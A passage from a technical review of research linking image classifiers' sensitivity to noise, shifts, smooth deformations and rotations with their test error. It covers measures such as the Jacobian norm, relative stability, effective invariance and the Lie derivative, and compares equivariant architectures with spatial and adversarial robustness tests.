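The Jacobian norm alone would be weak evidence, because the softmax could make it smaller near training images. A network is usually confident about its training images, which makes the softmax flat, while a path from one digit to another has to cross a decision boundary, where the softmax is steep. But transitions also became rarer near training images, and the softmax cannot explain this because transitions depend only on the hidden units. The result therefore supports Azulay and Weiss's finding that one-pixel shifts mostly affect unusual photographs, although a blend of three digits is a much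 stranger input than a photograph of a distant terrier.

Training appears to create these stable areas. In another network, Novak and colleagues took a plane through three training images and mapped where on it the units of the last hidden layer switch. After training, the images lay in areas with few switches.

### Comparing thousands of networks

The same team then trained 335,671 networks with randomly chosen settings. Widths ranged from 1 to 65,536 units and depths from 2 to 65 layers, with five activation functions and five optimisers. All were fully connected, not convolutional, because the measurements required too much computation to repeat on this scale for more complex designs.

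Of these networks, 2,160 classified every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, so their generalisation gap in accuracy equals their test error. Networks with a larger Jacobian norm tended to have a larger gap, and the same held on the other datasets. Novak and colleagues show this relation in scatter plots but do not give a correlation coefficient. Transitions did not predict the gap across networks of different sizes, mainly because larger networks have more units that can switch. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) later linked the density of linear regions to robustness, but left a bound on the generalisation gap to future work.

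Novak and colleagues also trained pairs of networks that differed in one respect. Four choices reduced both the gap and the Jacobian norm:

- correct labels instead of random ones;
- augmentation with shifts and flips;
- ReLU instead of HardSigmoid, an activation function that levels off at 0 and 1;
- updating the weights after small batches of images instead of after the whole training set.

The number of transitions usually fell too, except in the comparison of batch sizes. That comparison also changed the optimiser, so batch size may not be the cause. The augmentation result is the most relevant to transformation sensitivity, because training on shifted and flipped images made the networks less sensitive to noise even though the augmentation did not include noise.

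### Errors with very small norms

Within a single network, the test images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly errors. But some misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified images. The softmax explains why. With two classes and margin m:

‖J‖_F = √2 · p(1 − p) · ‖∇m‖

As with loss curvature, the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the correct class, makes the norm small for confident predictions. The table gives the norm when ‖∇m‖ is 1. The cross-entropy loss is −ln p.

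| Probability of the correct class | Prediction | Cross-entropy loss | Jacobian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | Correct, confident | 0.001 | 0.0014 |
| 0.6 | Correct, uncertain | 0.51 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | Wrong, uncertain | 0.92 | 0.34 |
| 0.001 | Wrong, confident | 6.9 | 0.0014 |

A confident error therefore looks as stable as a confident correct answer, like the mop that a network took for a terrier.

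Novak and colleagues derive a similar approximation for any number of classes. It assumes the class scores are about equally sensitive for every image, so differences between images come only from the probabilities. The approximation closely fitted their measurements. For a single image, the Jacobian norm may therefore add little information beyond the network's confidence.

### Convolutional and untrained networks

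Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, avoid this problem by measuring the class scores before the softmax. They add noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to test images, average the resulting changes over the K class scores, and take the variance of that average over images and noise:

S = Var[(1/K) Σ_k (s_k(x + ε) − s_k(x))]

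They connect S to the test loss in three steps:

1. They approximate the cross-entropy loss by √(E/2), where E is the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities.
2. E is the sum of bias (the error of the average prediction over many training runs), variance (how much predictions differ between runs) and label noise. For networks with almost no training loss and clean labels, they keep only the variance.
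3. In a ReLU network whose layers add no constants, the scores equal their own Jacobian multiplied by the image. The image and the noise therefore pass through the same matrix. If the weights behave like independent random numbers, the variance between runs is proportional to the response to noise.

The result is:

L ≈ √[½ · (K − 1)/K · (S σ_x²/σ_ε² + Σ)]

Here σ_x² is the mean squared pixel value, σ_ε² is the variance of the noise, and Σ is the contribution of any constants the layers add, which is usually close to zero. For example, with ten classes, σ_x² = 0.25, σ_ε² = 0.01, S = 0.04 and Σ = 0, the predicted loss is √0.45, about 0.67, and quadrupling S would double this loss. Trained weights are not independent random numbers, and Forouzesh and colleagues call the approximation crude.

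It nevertheless worked well in their main experiment. They trained AlexNet, VGG and ResNet models of various widths on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, few enough for the networks to reach almost zero training loss in a reasonable time. On logarithmic scales, the correlation between S and the test loss was 0.97. A small convolutional network also had much lower sensitivity and test loss than a fully connected one with the same number of weights (about 450,000).

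The correlation was weaker for VGG and ResNet models that reached test accuracies of up to 87%:

| Measure | Correlation with test loss, before softmax | Correlation with test loss, after softmax |
|---|---|---|
| S | 0.648 | 0.381 |
| Jacobian norm | 0.414 | 0.116 |

The Jacobian norm after the softmax, which tracked the gap between training and test accuracy across thousands of fully connected networks, was almost useless as a predictor here. Novak and colleagues had instead found the Jacobian of the probabilities more predictive than that of the scores. The two teams tested different networks, and Novak and colleagues predicted the accuracy gap while the other team predicted the test loss.

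S has its own weakness because it averages the changes over the classes. If noise raises one of two scores by 1 and lowers the other by 1, the average change is zero, but the margin between them moves by 2. S also increases when noise raises both scores by 1, even though the probabilities stay the same.

Forouzesh and colleagues also measured S before training. For an untrained, fully connected ReLU network with D inputs and M hidden layers of H units, whose weights come from a standard normal distribution, they derive:

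S = (D/K) · (H/2)^M · σ_ε²

Networks with a lower S before training had a lower test loss afterwards, including convolutional networks. This comparison requires unscaled starting weights and training without dropout, batch normalisation or max pooling. He and Xavier initialisation, the usual methods of choosing starting weights, scale them so that S does not depend on a layer's width. With these methods, S therefore cannot be used to compare networks of different widths before training.

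### Scores, labels and the choice of networks

Like the mean absolute change in probability, S depends on the scale of a network's scores. Halving all the scores divides S by 4 and the test loss by roughly 2, but does not change the predicted labels. Networks that differ only in the scale of their scores would therefore show a strong correlation between S and test loss, even though their error rates were identical.

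An experiment by Forouzesh and colleagues suggests that the difference between test loss and classification error matters in practice. Among four-layer networks trained on part of MNIST, S had a correlation of 0.96 with the test loss but −0.76 with the classification error, so the more sensitive networks tended to have a higher loss but make fewer mistakes. The researchers then applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's scores by a constant so that its confidence better matches its accuracy. The correlation with the loss was still 0.84, but the correlation with the error was close to zero, at 0.09.

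The scale of the scores can also drift during training. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a ResNet-50 on Fashion-MNIST with Adam and with stochastic gradient descent, and the test error was similar. After the network had fitted every training label, the path norm, a measure of the combined strength of the network's connections, kept rising with Adam but slowly fell with stochastic gradient descent. They suggest that Adam keeps enlarging the scores after the labels are fitted. They studied measures computed from the weights, but larger scores would also increase S.

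Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?*, found that the size of the scores can itself help explain the gap between training and test loss. They paired it with sharpness, which measures how much the training loss rises when the weights change. Such pairs ranked networks well in many settings. An earlier comparison of more than 40 measures found only weak agreement for formulas that merge sharpness and complexity into one number. *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence* (2026) also uses sensitivity as one of two factors, alongside the number of dimensions a network's features occupy. Neither paper tests whether the Jacobian norm predicts error on its own.

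Wrong labels can also break the link. In *Deep Double Descent via Smooth Interpolation*, Gamba, Englesson and colleagues (2022) trained convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10 with 20% of the labels wrong. The test error showed double descent: it fell, rose to a peak at about the width where networks could just fit every label, and then fell again. The average gradient of the loss at the training images peaked at about the same width. Novak's results would suggest this relation.

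The team then made all the labels random and trained ResNets of different widths. Sensitivity around the training images again peaked and then fell as the networks grew, but accuracy stayed near chance at every width. In a milder version, they changed 80% of the labels in 20 of CIFAR-100's classes. The test error still showed double descent for the unaffected classes but not for the corrupted ones. Low sensitivity means that a network gives similar outputs for similar images, which helps only if the labels it has learned are correct.

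When labels are random, the relation between sensitivity and test error also depends on whether the networks can fit them. Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, measured the largest Jacobian norm over the training images. This norm is a lower bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, the greatest change in output per unit change in input. In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-100, the norm rose and fell with the test loss as width increased. But as they randomised more of the labels in CIFAR-10, it first rose and then fell. A network that cannot memorise random labels does best by giving nearly the same output for every image, and a constant output has zero sensitivity. The 2018 study excluded this case by selecting 2,160 networks that had all reached 100% training accuracy.

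The relation between sensitivity and test error can reverse when comparing stages of training instead of finished networks. Khromov and Singh found that the largest Jacobian norm of a small fully connected network grew 63-fold during training. *Neural Expansion* (2026) appears to show the opposite, reporting a correlation of 0.99 between test accuracy and the average distance an image can move in a given direction before its label changes. That figure comes from ten epochs of training one type of fully connected network on MNIST, and any two quantities that rise steadily over ten epochs will correlate strongly.

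The two results are compatible because they concern different directions. In *Neural Expansion*, the average distance grew from about 7 after one epoch to 11.5 after 50, but it shrank in the directions the network was most sensitive to. The largest Jacobian norm depends only on the most sensitive direction, so it can grow while the network becomes more stable in most other directions. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, only 10 to 15 of the 3,072 directions substantially affected the last hidden layer.

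### Reducing sensitivity during training

The paired tests of 2018 show that augmentation or correct labels can lower both sensitivity and error, but they don't show that lower sensitivity causes the lower error. A more direct test is to penalise the Jacobian during training. In *Matrix-Free Two-to-Infinity and One-to-Two Norms Estimation*, Tsyganov, Frolov and colleagues (2025) developed a fast way to estimate the length of a Jacobian's longest row and used the estimate as a penalty. Their image classifiers generalised better than those trained with earlier Jacobian penalties.

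Even if penalising the Jacobian norm improved test performance, this would not prove that the norm explains why one network generalises better than another. Cheng and colleagues give the example of weight decay, which often improves test performance. But doubling the weights of one layer in a ReLU network and halving those of the next leaves every prediction unchanged, so the size of the weights is an unreliable way to compare networks.

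A penalty that is too strong harms performance. *The Geometric Alignment Tax* (2026) applied one to the hidden layers of a small sequence model. Raising the penalty's strength from 0.001 to 1 increased a stability score from 0.467 to 0.491, but increased the validation loss from 0.81 to 1.07. The model did not process images, so the size of this trade-off may be different for image models.

Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, explain why sensitivity cannot simply go to zero. If the Jacobian vanishes, the network gives a constant output throughout each linear region and loses the ability to separate classes. They prove that, under certain constraints, the most robust classifier responds at each training image only to changes along the image itself:

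J = c xᵀ

Here J is the Jacobian of the class scores, x is the image as a list of pixel values, and c holds one number per class. For a hypothetical two-pixel image with values 3 and 4, the scores would change if the values increased proportionally, by 0.3 and 0.4, but not if they changed by 0.4 and −0.3.

The theory applies best when training images are sparse. In a network trained on part of MNIST, this alignment weakened as Walker and colleagues increased augmentation. But it shows that two networks with the same Jacobian norm can respond to quite different changes in an image, so a low average response to noise does not guarantee a low response to shifts.

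## Sensitivity to geometric changes and test error

A network can respond weakly to noise and strongly to shifts, so relating geometric changes to test error requires measuring the network's sensitivity to those changes directly. Petrini, Favero and colleagues (2021) did this for diffeomorphisms in *Relative stability toward diffeomorphisms indicates performance in deep nets*. A diffeomorphism is a smooth deformation with a smooth inverse, so it bends and stretches an image without tearing or folding it.

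They object that earlier tests of small shifts, including those of Azulay and Weiss and of Zhang, either produced images with very different statistics from the training set or cropped the image. Cropping isn't a diffeomorphism because some content leaves the frame. This is a good reason to test separately whether networks learn to ignore smooth deformations, but it is a weaker criticism of Azulay and Weiss's crop protocol, which copies the usual training procedure.

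### Random deformations of a controlled size

A deformation moves each point (u, v) of the image by a small displacement, where u and v run from 0 to 1 across the picture. The horizontal part is a sum of waves:

τ_u(u, v) = Σ C_ij sin(iπu) sin(jπv), over i, j ≥ 1 with i² + j² ≤ c²

The sines are zero at the edges, so the border of the image stays in place. Each C_ij is a random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and variance T/(i² + j²). The vertical part has the same form, with its own random numbers. T, which Petrini and colleagues call the temperature, sets the overall strength of the deformation, and the cut-off c removes the finer waves. At c = 3, the value in their main comparison of networks, the horizontal and vertical parts each contain only four wave patterns.

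This is a maximum-entropy distribution, the most random one possible for a given average amount of stretching. It therefore produces typical deformations, whereas Manitest and ManiFool search for the smallest transformation that changes the network's prediction.

For an image n pixels wide and a large c, the typical displacement δ, in pixels, satisfies:

δ² ≈ (π/4) n² T ln c

If T is too large, the image folds over itself and shapes break up. If δ is far below one pixel, the result depends mainly on the interpolation method. Petrini and colleagues therefore used δ = 1, where two interpolation methods gave similar results.

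### Relative stability

Their measure, relative stability, compares the effect of a deformation with the effect of noise:

R_f = median of ‖f(τx) − f(x)‖² / median of ‖f(x + η) − f(x)‖²

Here f(x) is the network's output for image x, τx is the deformed image, and η is random noise that changes the pixel values as much as an average deformation does. Despite the name, a lower R_f means greater stability. Using means instead of medians led to the same conclusions.

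Suppose a network gives an image scores of 2 and 1. A deformation changes them to 2.1 and 0.9, so the squared change is 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. Noise of the same size changes them to 1.4 and 1.2, a squared change of 0.36 + 0.04 = 0.40. For this image, the ratio is 0.02/0.40 = 0.05. Doubling all the scores would quadruple both squared changes and leave the ratio at 0.05, so R_f does not depend on the scale of the scores, unlike the noise measure of Forouzesh and colleagues.

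Before training, R_f was close to 1 in two families of convolutional networks, ResNets and EfficientNets, on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which means they were about as sensitive to smooth deformations as to noise. After training, R_f was usually between 0.01 and 0.1, and it fell steadily from the early layers to the late ones. In a simple fully connected network, R_f rose above 1 after training. In LeNet, an early convolutional network, it fell only to about 0.6 on CIFAR-10 and stayed above 1 on the other datasets tested.

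R_f began to fall only after about 1,000 training images, and in ResNets it then decreased roughly in inverse proportion to the size of the training set. Training on shifted or smoothly deformed images had surprisingly little effect on R_f, and a ResNet-18 became relatively stable even without augmentation.

The main result comes from 15 architectures trained on CIFAR-10. Their test errors approximately followed:

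test error ≈ 0.2 √R_f

A network with an R_f of 0.05 would have a test error of about 4.5%, and reducing R_f to a quarter of its value would halve the error. The correlation between R_f and test error was 0.97 on logarithmic scales.

To find out where this correlation came from, Petrini and colleagues split R_f into the ratio D_f / G_f. D_f is the output change under deformation and G_f is the output change under noise, each divided by the typical difference between the outputs for two test images. The table gives the correlation of each measure with test error.

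| Dataset | Deformation, D_f | Noise, G_f | Ratio, R_f |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.62 | −0.85 | 0.97 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.72 | −0.68 | 0.94 |
| MNIST | 0.71 | −0.43 | 0.75 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.87 | −0.28 | 0.81 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 0.69 | −0.66 | 0.74 |

Petrini and colleagues conclude that absolute stability under deformation does not correlate strongly with performance. This holds reasonably well on CIFAR-10, but on SVHN D_f was a better predictor than R_f, and on MNIST and Tiny ImageNet the two were close. The correlation of 0.97 is the highest in the table and shouldn't be taken as typical.

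More surprisingly, the noise column shows that networks more sensitive to noise tended to make fewer errors on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, the noise part predicted the error better than the deformation part did. Novak and colleagues had found the opposite relation for the Jacobian norm, but their networks were fully connected and their measure describes the response to extremely faint noise. G_f uses noise as large as a one-pixel deformation and adjusts for the spread of the outputs. Both results can therefore be correct, but it is unclear which of these differences reverses the relation.

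Petrini and colleagues suggest that a good network's output needs to change steeply near the boundary between classes. Suppose only the first of two coordinates determines the label, and two training points with different labels lie at (0.9, 0) and (1.1, 5). A network that uses only the first coordinate has to change its output over a distance of 0.2, while one that uses both can spread the change over a distance of about 5. The first network is more sensitive to noise near the boundary, but it has learned the correct rule and applies it whatever the second coordinate is.

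### How training discards spatial information

Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How deep convolutional neural networks lose spatial information with training*, looked for the mechanism and found two operations that training can produce.

Spatial pooling combines neighbouring positions. A filter with equal weights does this even in a network without pooling layers. If a feature map contains a single spike of 6, moving the spike by one place changes two values by 6. A filter three positions wide with equal weights turns the spike into 2, 2, 2, and the same move changes two values by only 2.

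Channel pooling combines different feature maps. If one filter detects vertical edges and another is the same filter rotated by a quarter turn, rotating the image by a quarter turn swaps their responses, so a later layer that adds them gives the same total for both orientations. Similar combinations can reduce sensitivity to local stretching.

To separate the two operations, Tomasini and colleagues randomly reconnected the channels between successive layers of trained VGG networks and left every filter unchanged. This destroys channel pooling but preserves spatial pooling. R_f still fell with depth, but less than in the original networks, so the networks had learned both kinds of pooling.

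The filters support this. In an 11-layer VGG trained on CIFAR-10, the filters in layers 2 to 6 became smoother during training, but those in layers 1, 7 and 8, where reconnecting the channels had the largest effect, did not. In networks trained on ImageNet, the filters became smoother in every layer except the first. Smooth filters also blur their input, so training moves these networks some way towards filters that would reduce aliasing, although the ReLUs can still create new fine detail.

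Tomasini and colleagues then used a simple task to explain why sensitivity to noise increases. Each image contains two bright pixels on an empty background, and the label depends only on whether they are closer together than a set distance. Convolutional networks solved the task by learning nearly equal weights and made no errors on new images.

In these networks, ReLUs prevent noise from cancelling. Noise values of +1, −1, +1 and −1 add up to zero, but a ReLU turns them into 1, 0, 1 and 0, which add up to 2. This positive remainder grows with the number of positions that the later layers pool.

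Let A be the width over which one bright pixel affects a layer. The theory predicts that G_f is proportional to A, and that D_f is proportional to 1/A² in networks without stride and to 1/A in networks with stride, which solved a variant of the task. Doubling A should therefore divide R_f by 8 without stride and by 4 with it. Measurements matched these predictions over most of the trained networks' depth.

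When Tomasini and colleagues replaced the ReLU with tanh, a function that treats positive and negative values symmetrically, sensitivity to noise no longer grew with pooling. The high noise sensitivity of accurate networks may be partly a side effect of combining ReLUs with pooling, rather than a requirement for accuracy. They did not test how this change affects accuracy on photographs.

### Effective invariance

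Deng, Gould and Zheng (2022), in *On the Strong Correlation Between Model Invariance and Generalization*, compared far more networks, using rotation and the removal of colour. Their measure, effective invariance, combines agreement with confidence:

EI = √(p · p_t) if the predicted class stays the same, and 0 otherwise

Here p and p_t are the highest class probabilities for the original and the transformed image. If a network labels both versions "dog", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, EI is 0.6. If the labels differ, EI is 0 however close the two probabilities are. The network's score is its average EI over all test images.

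The 150 networks ranged from VGGs to vision transformers. One hundred were trained only on ImageNet, and the other 50 were also trained on additional labelled or unlabelled images. Deng and colleagues rotated the images by 90, 180 and 270 degrees to avoid interpolation. They compared EI with accuracy on a logit scale, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%.

For rotation, the linear correlation was above 0.915 and the rank correlation above 0.875 on the main test sets, which included sketches and artistic renditions of ImageNet classes. For greyscale images, the linear correlation was 0.90 on the ImageNet validation set, 0.87 on a newly collected version of it and 0.94 on the renditions. The correlation may be higher on the renditions because colour is often unreliable in artworks.

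The relation was less orderly on two very hard test sets, one of heavily blurred photographs and one of photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. On these sets, 83 of the networks were less than 20% accurate. The linear correlation was still above 0.88, but the rank correlations ranged from 0.703 to 0.858. Most networks trained only on ImageNet formed a scattered cluster at low accuracy, while those trained on more data extended in a line away from it. The high linear correlation therefore comes largely from the difference between these groups.

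The choice of measure also matters. Deng and colleagues repeated the comparison using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of class probabilities differ. A more invariant network should have a lower divergence. On the ordinary validation set, the divergence's correlation with accuracy was −0.86, almost as strong as EI's 0.93. On three other test sets it ranged from −0.30 to 0.13, while EI's stayed above 0.9. Hard images often produce nearly equal probabilities for many classes, so the divergence can be small even when the top class changes.

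EI avoids this problem by including confidence, but that makes it harder to interpret, because a network's EI can rise when it becomes more confident but no more stable. More accurate networks may also have larger margins, which make their labels less likely to change under any transformation. On the harder sets, average confidence and label agreement each correlated less well with accuracy than EI did. EI therefore combines two useful signals, and its correlation with accuracy can't be attributed to invariance alone.

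### The Lie derivative

Quarter turns are large changes. Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022), in *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, measured the response to infinitely small ones. Let T_t be a transformation of size t, such as a shift by t pixels. For a network's class scores, the Lie derivative is:

Lf(x) = d/dt f(T_t x), at t = 0

If shifting an image by 0.01 pixels raises a score from 2.000 to 2.003, the derivative is about 0.3 per pixel. A feature map should move with the image, so the calculation for it first undoes the transformation in the output and then takes the derivative, which is zero for an equivariant layer.

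The local equivariance error is the average of the squared Lie derivatives over outputs and images. For one image and two outputs with derivatives of 0.3 and −0.1, it is (0.09 + 0.01)/2 = 0.05. Like the mean absolute change in probability, it depends on the scale of the outputs.

An advantage of the Lie derivative is that it can be divided among the layers. For a layer h followed by a layer f:

L(f∘h)(x) = (Lf)(h(x)) + J_f · Lh(x)

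The Jacobian J_f describes how f amplifies small changes. If h contributes an error of 0.2, and f multiplies it by 3 and adds its own error of −0.1, the total error is 0.5. Errors with opposite signs can cancel, so the sizes of the layers' contributions need not add up to the size of the total.

Gruver and colleagues applied this method to 100 ImageNet images to find which layers of pretrained networks break equivariance. In convolutional networks, much of the error came from downsampling and from nonlinear layers. Tests with whole-pixel shifts miss the contribution of the nonlinear layers, which on their own break equivariance only under fractional shifts. Both kinds of layer can cause aliasing, which can make a movement appear reversed. For example, a wave of seven cycles and a wave of three can look the same when sampled at ten evenly spaced points. If the seven-cycle wave moves right,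 its samples match those of a three-cycle wave moving left.

In vision transformers, the first step, which cuts the image into patches, contributed the most to the error. The rest was spread across the other nonlinear layers. In a ResNet-50, each layer's share of the error was almost the same for rotation and rescaling as for shifts. This supports aliasing as a common cause. Convolutions have built-in equivariance to shifts but not to rotations, so one might have expected them to contribute more to the error for rotation.

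Gruver and colleagues then measured 410 pretrained classifiers. More accurate networks had lower equivariance errors for shifts, rotations and shears (slanting distortions). Convolutional networks had no clear advantage over transformers of the same accuracy. Label consistency under shifts of up to ten pixels showed similar trends, so the result doesn't depend only on tiny shifts or on the scale of the outputs.

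Blur pooling reduced a ResNet-50's error, but larger networks, more data and better training could reduce it further. One training method that helped was to blend pairs of photographs and paste patches of one into another, which has no obvious connection to shifts.

The error was also larger on test images than on training images, and larger still on photographs of tissue samples and retinas. The increase was similar in convolutional networks and transformers. This agrees with Azulay and Weiss's finding that networks are less stable on unusual images and extends it to transformers. However, the comparison does not control for the margin.

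Gruver and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained vision transformer, a general-purpose network, on handwritten digits rotated to random angles. Its test error was 1.14%, within the range of 0.68% to 2.28% for six networks designed for rotation.

Bruintjes, Motyka and van Gemert (2023), in *What Affects Learned Equivariance in Deep Image Recognition Models?*, measured how closely the inner-layer feature maps of a transformed image matched the transformed feature maps of the original, allowing the match to appear in a different channel. Across six ImageNet networks, equivariance to shifts correlated somewhat with accuracy in the early and middle layers, and almost perfectly just before the softmax. Equivariance to rotation correlated little with accuracy before global pooling. With only six networks, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level, so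 the weaker correlations are uncertain.

Bruintjes and colleagues also found more equivariance in the inner layers of convolutional networks than in those of transformers. This is compatible with Gruver's results, because two networks can be equally stable at the output even if one discards positional information much later.

### Ranking networks without labels

R_f, effective invariance (EI) and the Lie derivative can be computed without labels, so someone with several networks and only unlabelled test images could use them to guess which network is most accurate. Deng and colleagues propose this use for EI. They also tested individual networks on differently corrupted versions of ImageNet, and found that the correlation between EI and accuracy across these versions was above 0.93 for a ResNet-152, a DenseNet-121 and a vision transformer.

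The ranking is approximate. A rank correlation of 0.70, the lowest value on the hard test sets, would mean that about one in four pairs of networks is ranked in the wrong order if the scores followed a two-dimensional normal distribution. Choosing among several good candidates is also harder than separating an old VGG from a recent transformer, and the published correlations include many such easy comparisons.

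The method can also fail completely for networks outside the range studied. Like the flip rate, EI gives a nearly perfect score to a network that labels every picture "dog" with high confidence. Deng and colleagues warn that networks with built-in rotation invariance may not follow the trend, because their design keeps predictions stable whether or not those predictions are correct.

### Whether invariance improves accuracy

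Stability and accuracy could correlate across networks because stability improves accuracy, or because better data and training improve both. Tomasini and Wyart (2024), in *How Deep Networks Learn Sparse and Hierarchical Data*, propose a specific common cause. They generate artificial data in which each class consists of large features, each made up of smaller ones. Several combinations of small features, which they call synonyms, can represent the same large feature. Blank spaces between the small features let them move slightly without changing the label.

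All versions of a large feature, whether moved or replaced by a synonym, have the same statistical relation to the label. Once the training set is large enough to reveal this relation, a network can learn to treat all of them alike. In the experiments, networks became insensitive to movement and to synonyms at about the same training-set size, which was also where the test error dropped. For convolutional networks matched to the structure of the data, this size was proportional to:

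(b + 1)² · n · m^L

Here n is the number of classes, m the number of synonyms, L the number of levels and b the number of blank spaces per feature. With ten classes, ten synonyms, two levels and two blank spaces, the product is 9 × 10 × 100 = 9,000. A third level would multiply it by ten.

In this account, stability under deformation shows that the network has learned the hierarchy of features, and its accuracy comes from that hierarchy. Tomasini and Wyart could not test this on photographs because they had no way to replace part of a real image with a synonym.

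A more direct test is to build invariance into a network and see whether accuracy improves. *Quick ViTs* (2025) built equivariance to quarter turns and reflections into vision transformers. One version reached 83.0% accuracy on ImageNet. Replacing only its equivariant first layer with an unrestricted one reduced this to 82.4%. *Tunable Soft Equivariance with Guarantees* (2026) added approximate rotation equivariance to pretrained networks, including DINOv2 and ResNet-50. On ImageNet, its method had the highest accuracy of those compared and the lowest or joint-lowest invariance error.

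Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026) separate the effects more clearly in *Benefit of Structured Representations*. They modified ConvNeXt so that its features are exactly equivariant to quarter turns, and trained it on nine datasets of 3,300 to 262,000 images. One version passed these features directly to the final classifier, which could still use the image's orientation. Another converted them into a description that is the same for all four orientations. The third network was an ordinary ConvNeXt trained on rotated copies of the images.

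| Network, trained from scratch | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ConvNeXt | 57.3% |
| Ordinary ConvNeXt, rotated training images | 49.5% |
| Equivariant features, invariant output | 62.5% |
| Equivariant features, output can use orientation | 67.5% |

The third network in the table, whose output is invariant, was five points less accurate than the version whose output can depend on orientation, which suggests that invariance of the output is not what improved accuracy. On SUN397, a set of scene photographs, it was even less accurate than the ordinary ConvNeXt (27.7% compared with 35.8%), probably because knowing which way is up helps to recognise a scene. Training on rotated images, the usual way to teach invariance, reduced average accuracy by 7.7 points.

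The benefit of equivariant features was largest when data were scarce. It shrank by 9.7 points for each tenfold increase in the number of training images, and would reach zero at about 267,000 images if the trend continued. After pretraining on ImageNet, the equivariant network was 2.8 points less accurate than the ordinary one. The gain was only 1.9 points on tissue samples, which have no natural orientation, and 27.9 points on photographs of aircraft, which nearly always appear upright. Hölzl and colleagues conclude that equivariance compensates for a lack of data. However, the equivariant network has about a sixth as many weights, so the two networks differ in more than their response to rotation.

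Quarter turns change an image more than a one-pixel shift or a slight deformation does, and a network that ignores them discards information that can be useful in upright photographs. For small shifts, the closest comparable intervention is Zhang's blur pooling, which raised both consistency and accuracy on ImageNet. But blurring also changes which details reach the later layers, so even there the gain in accuracy may not have come from the added stability.

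## How transformation sensitivity relates to other kinds of robustness

A network that gives the same answer when an image is shifted by one pixel may still fail when the image is rotated, blurred or deliberately attacked. Average-case tests apply random or everyday changes, while worst-case tests search a set of ordinary transformations for one that causes an error. Adversarial tests let an attacker change every pixel value separately, usually by no more than a small limit ε. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, uses the network's gradient to change the image in several steps towards an error. Adversarial training trains the network on images attacked in this way.

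### The worst rotation and shift

In *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017) rotated test images by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width. They tried 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, for 775 combinations per image. An image counted as correct only if the network classified all 775 versions correctly. In the table, "worst of ten" means training on whichever of ten random combinations produced the highest loss.

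| Dataset and training | Accuracy, unchanged images | Accuracy, one random combination | Accuracy, all 775 combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 99.3% | 94.2% | 26.0% |
| MNIST, adversarial | 98.7% | 88.0% | 1.2% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 92.6% | 60.9% | 2.8% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 80.2% | 58.3% | 6.0% |
| CIFAR-10, random rotations and shifts | 90.0% | 90.9% | 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10, worst of ten | 91.3% | 92.4% | 69.2% |
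| ImageNet, ordinary | 76.0% | 63.4% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet, random rotations and shifts | 66.0% | 68.6% | 32.9% |
| ImageNet, worst of ten | 76.1% | 73.2% | 52.8% |

Random tests can miss rare failures. If only one of the 775 combinations makes the network misclassify an image, ten random tries will find it 1.3% of the time. If a fifth of them do, ten tries will find at least one 89% of the time. Ten random tries produced nearly two-thirds of the full drop in the ordinary ImageNet network's accuracy, lowering it to 47.8%, so harmful combinations must be common for many images.

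A search that followed the gradient lowered accuracy less than ten random tries did, leaving it at 63.1%. The loss has many separate peaks as the angle and shift vary, and the search gets stuck on a low one. Engstrom and colleagues therefore question how close guided searches such as ManiFool come to the true worst case. They also ruled out lost image content as the main cause of the drop in accuracy. An ImageNet network trained and tested on photographs with black borders, which kept all the content in the frame, still fell to 15.4% accuracy.

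Adversarial training gave little protection against rotations and shifts. On MNIST it made the network much worse, even for shifts alone, where worst-case accuracy fell from 89.8% to 34.1%. On CIFAR-10 it raised worst-case accuracy by three points but lowered accuracy on unchanged images by 12. This is because adversarial training covers only pixel changes up to a limit ε, commonly 8 of 255 brightness levels for CIFAR-10. Moving a sharp black-and-white edge by one pixel changes the pixels along it by 255 levels, about 32 times as much, so even a small rotation far exceeds this limit. When Engstrom and colleagues combined pixel attacks with rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up, which suggests that the two weaknesses are separate.

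Training on the transformations worked better, although random rotations and shifts barely helped on ImageNet. Worst-of-ten training raised worst-case accuracy there by 21 points without reducing accuracy on unchanged images, but took about six times as long. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) added a penalty to this kind of training, and the resulting networks outperformed several designed for invariance. Training alone can never guarantee invariance, as *Training or Architecture?* (2021) points out, but a network's design can also help. *Robustness of Rotation-Equivariant Networks to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dumont, Maggio and Montalvo, 2018) found rotation-equivariant networks significantly less vulnerable to geometric attacks than ordinary ones.

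### Corruptions and image sequences

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built two average-case tests from the ImageNet validation photographs. ImageNet-C measures accuracy under 15 corruptions, such as noise, motion blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. The score for corruption c divides a network's error rates E by those of AlexNet:

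corruption error = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c), for severities s from 1 to 5

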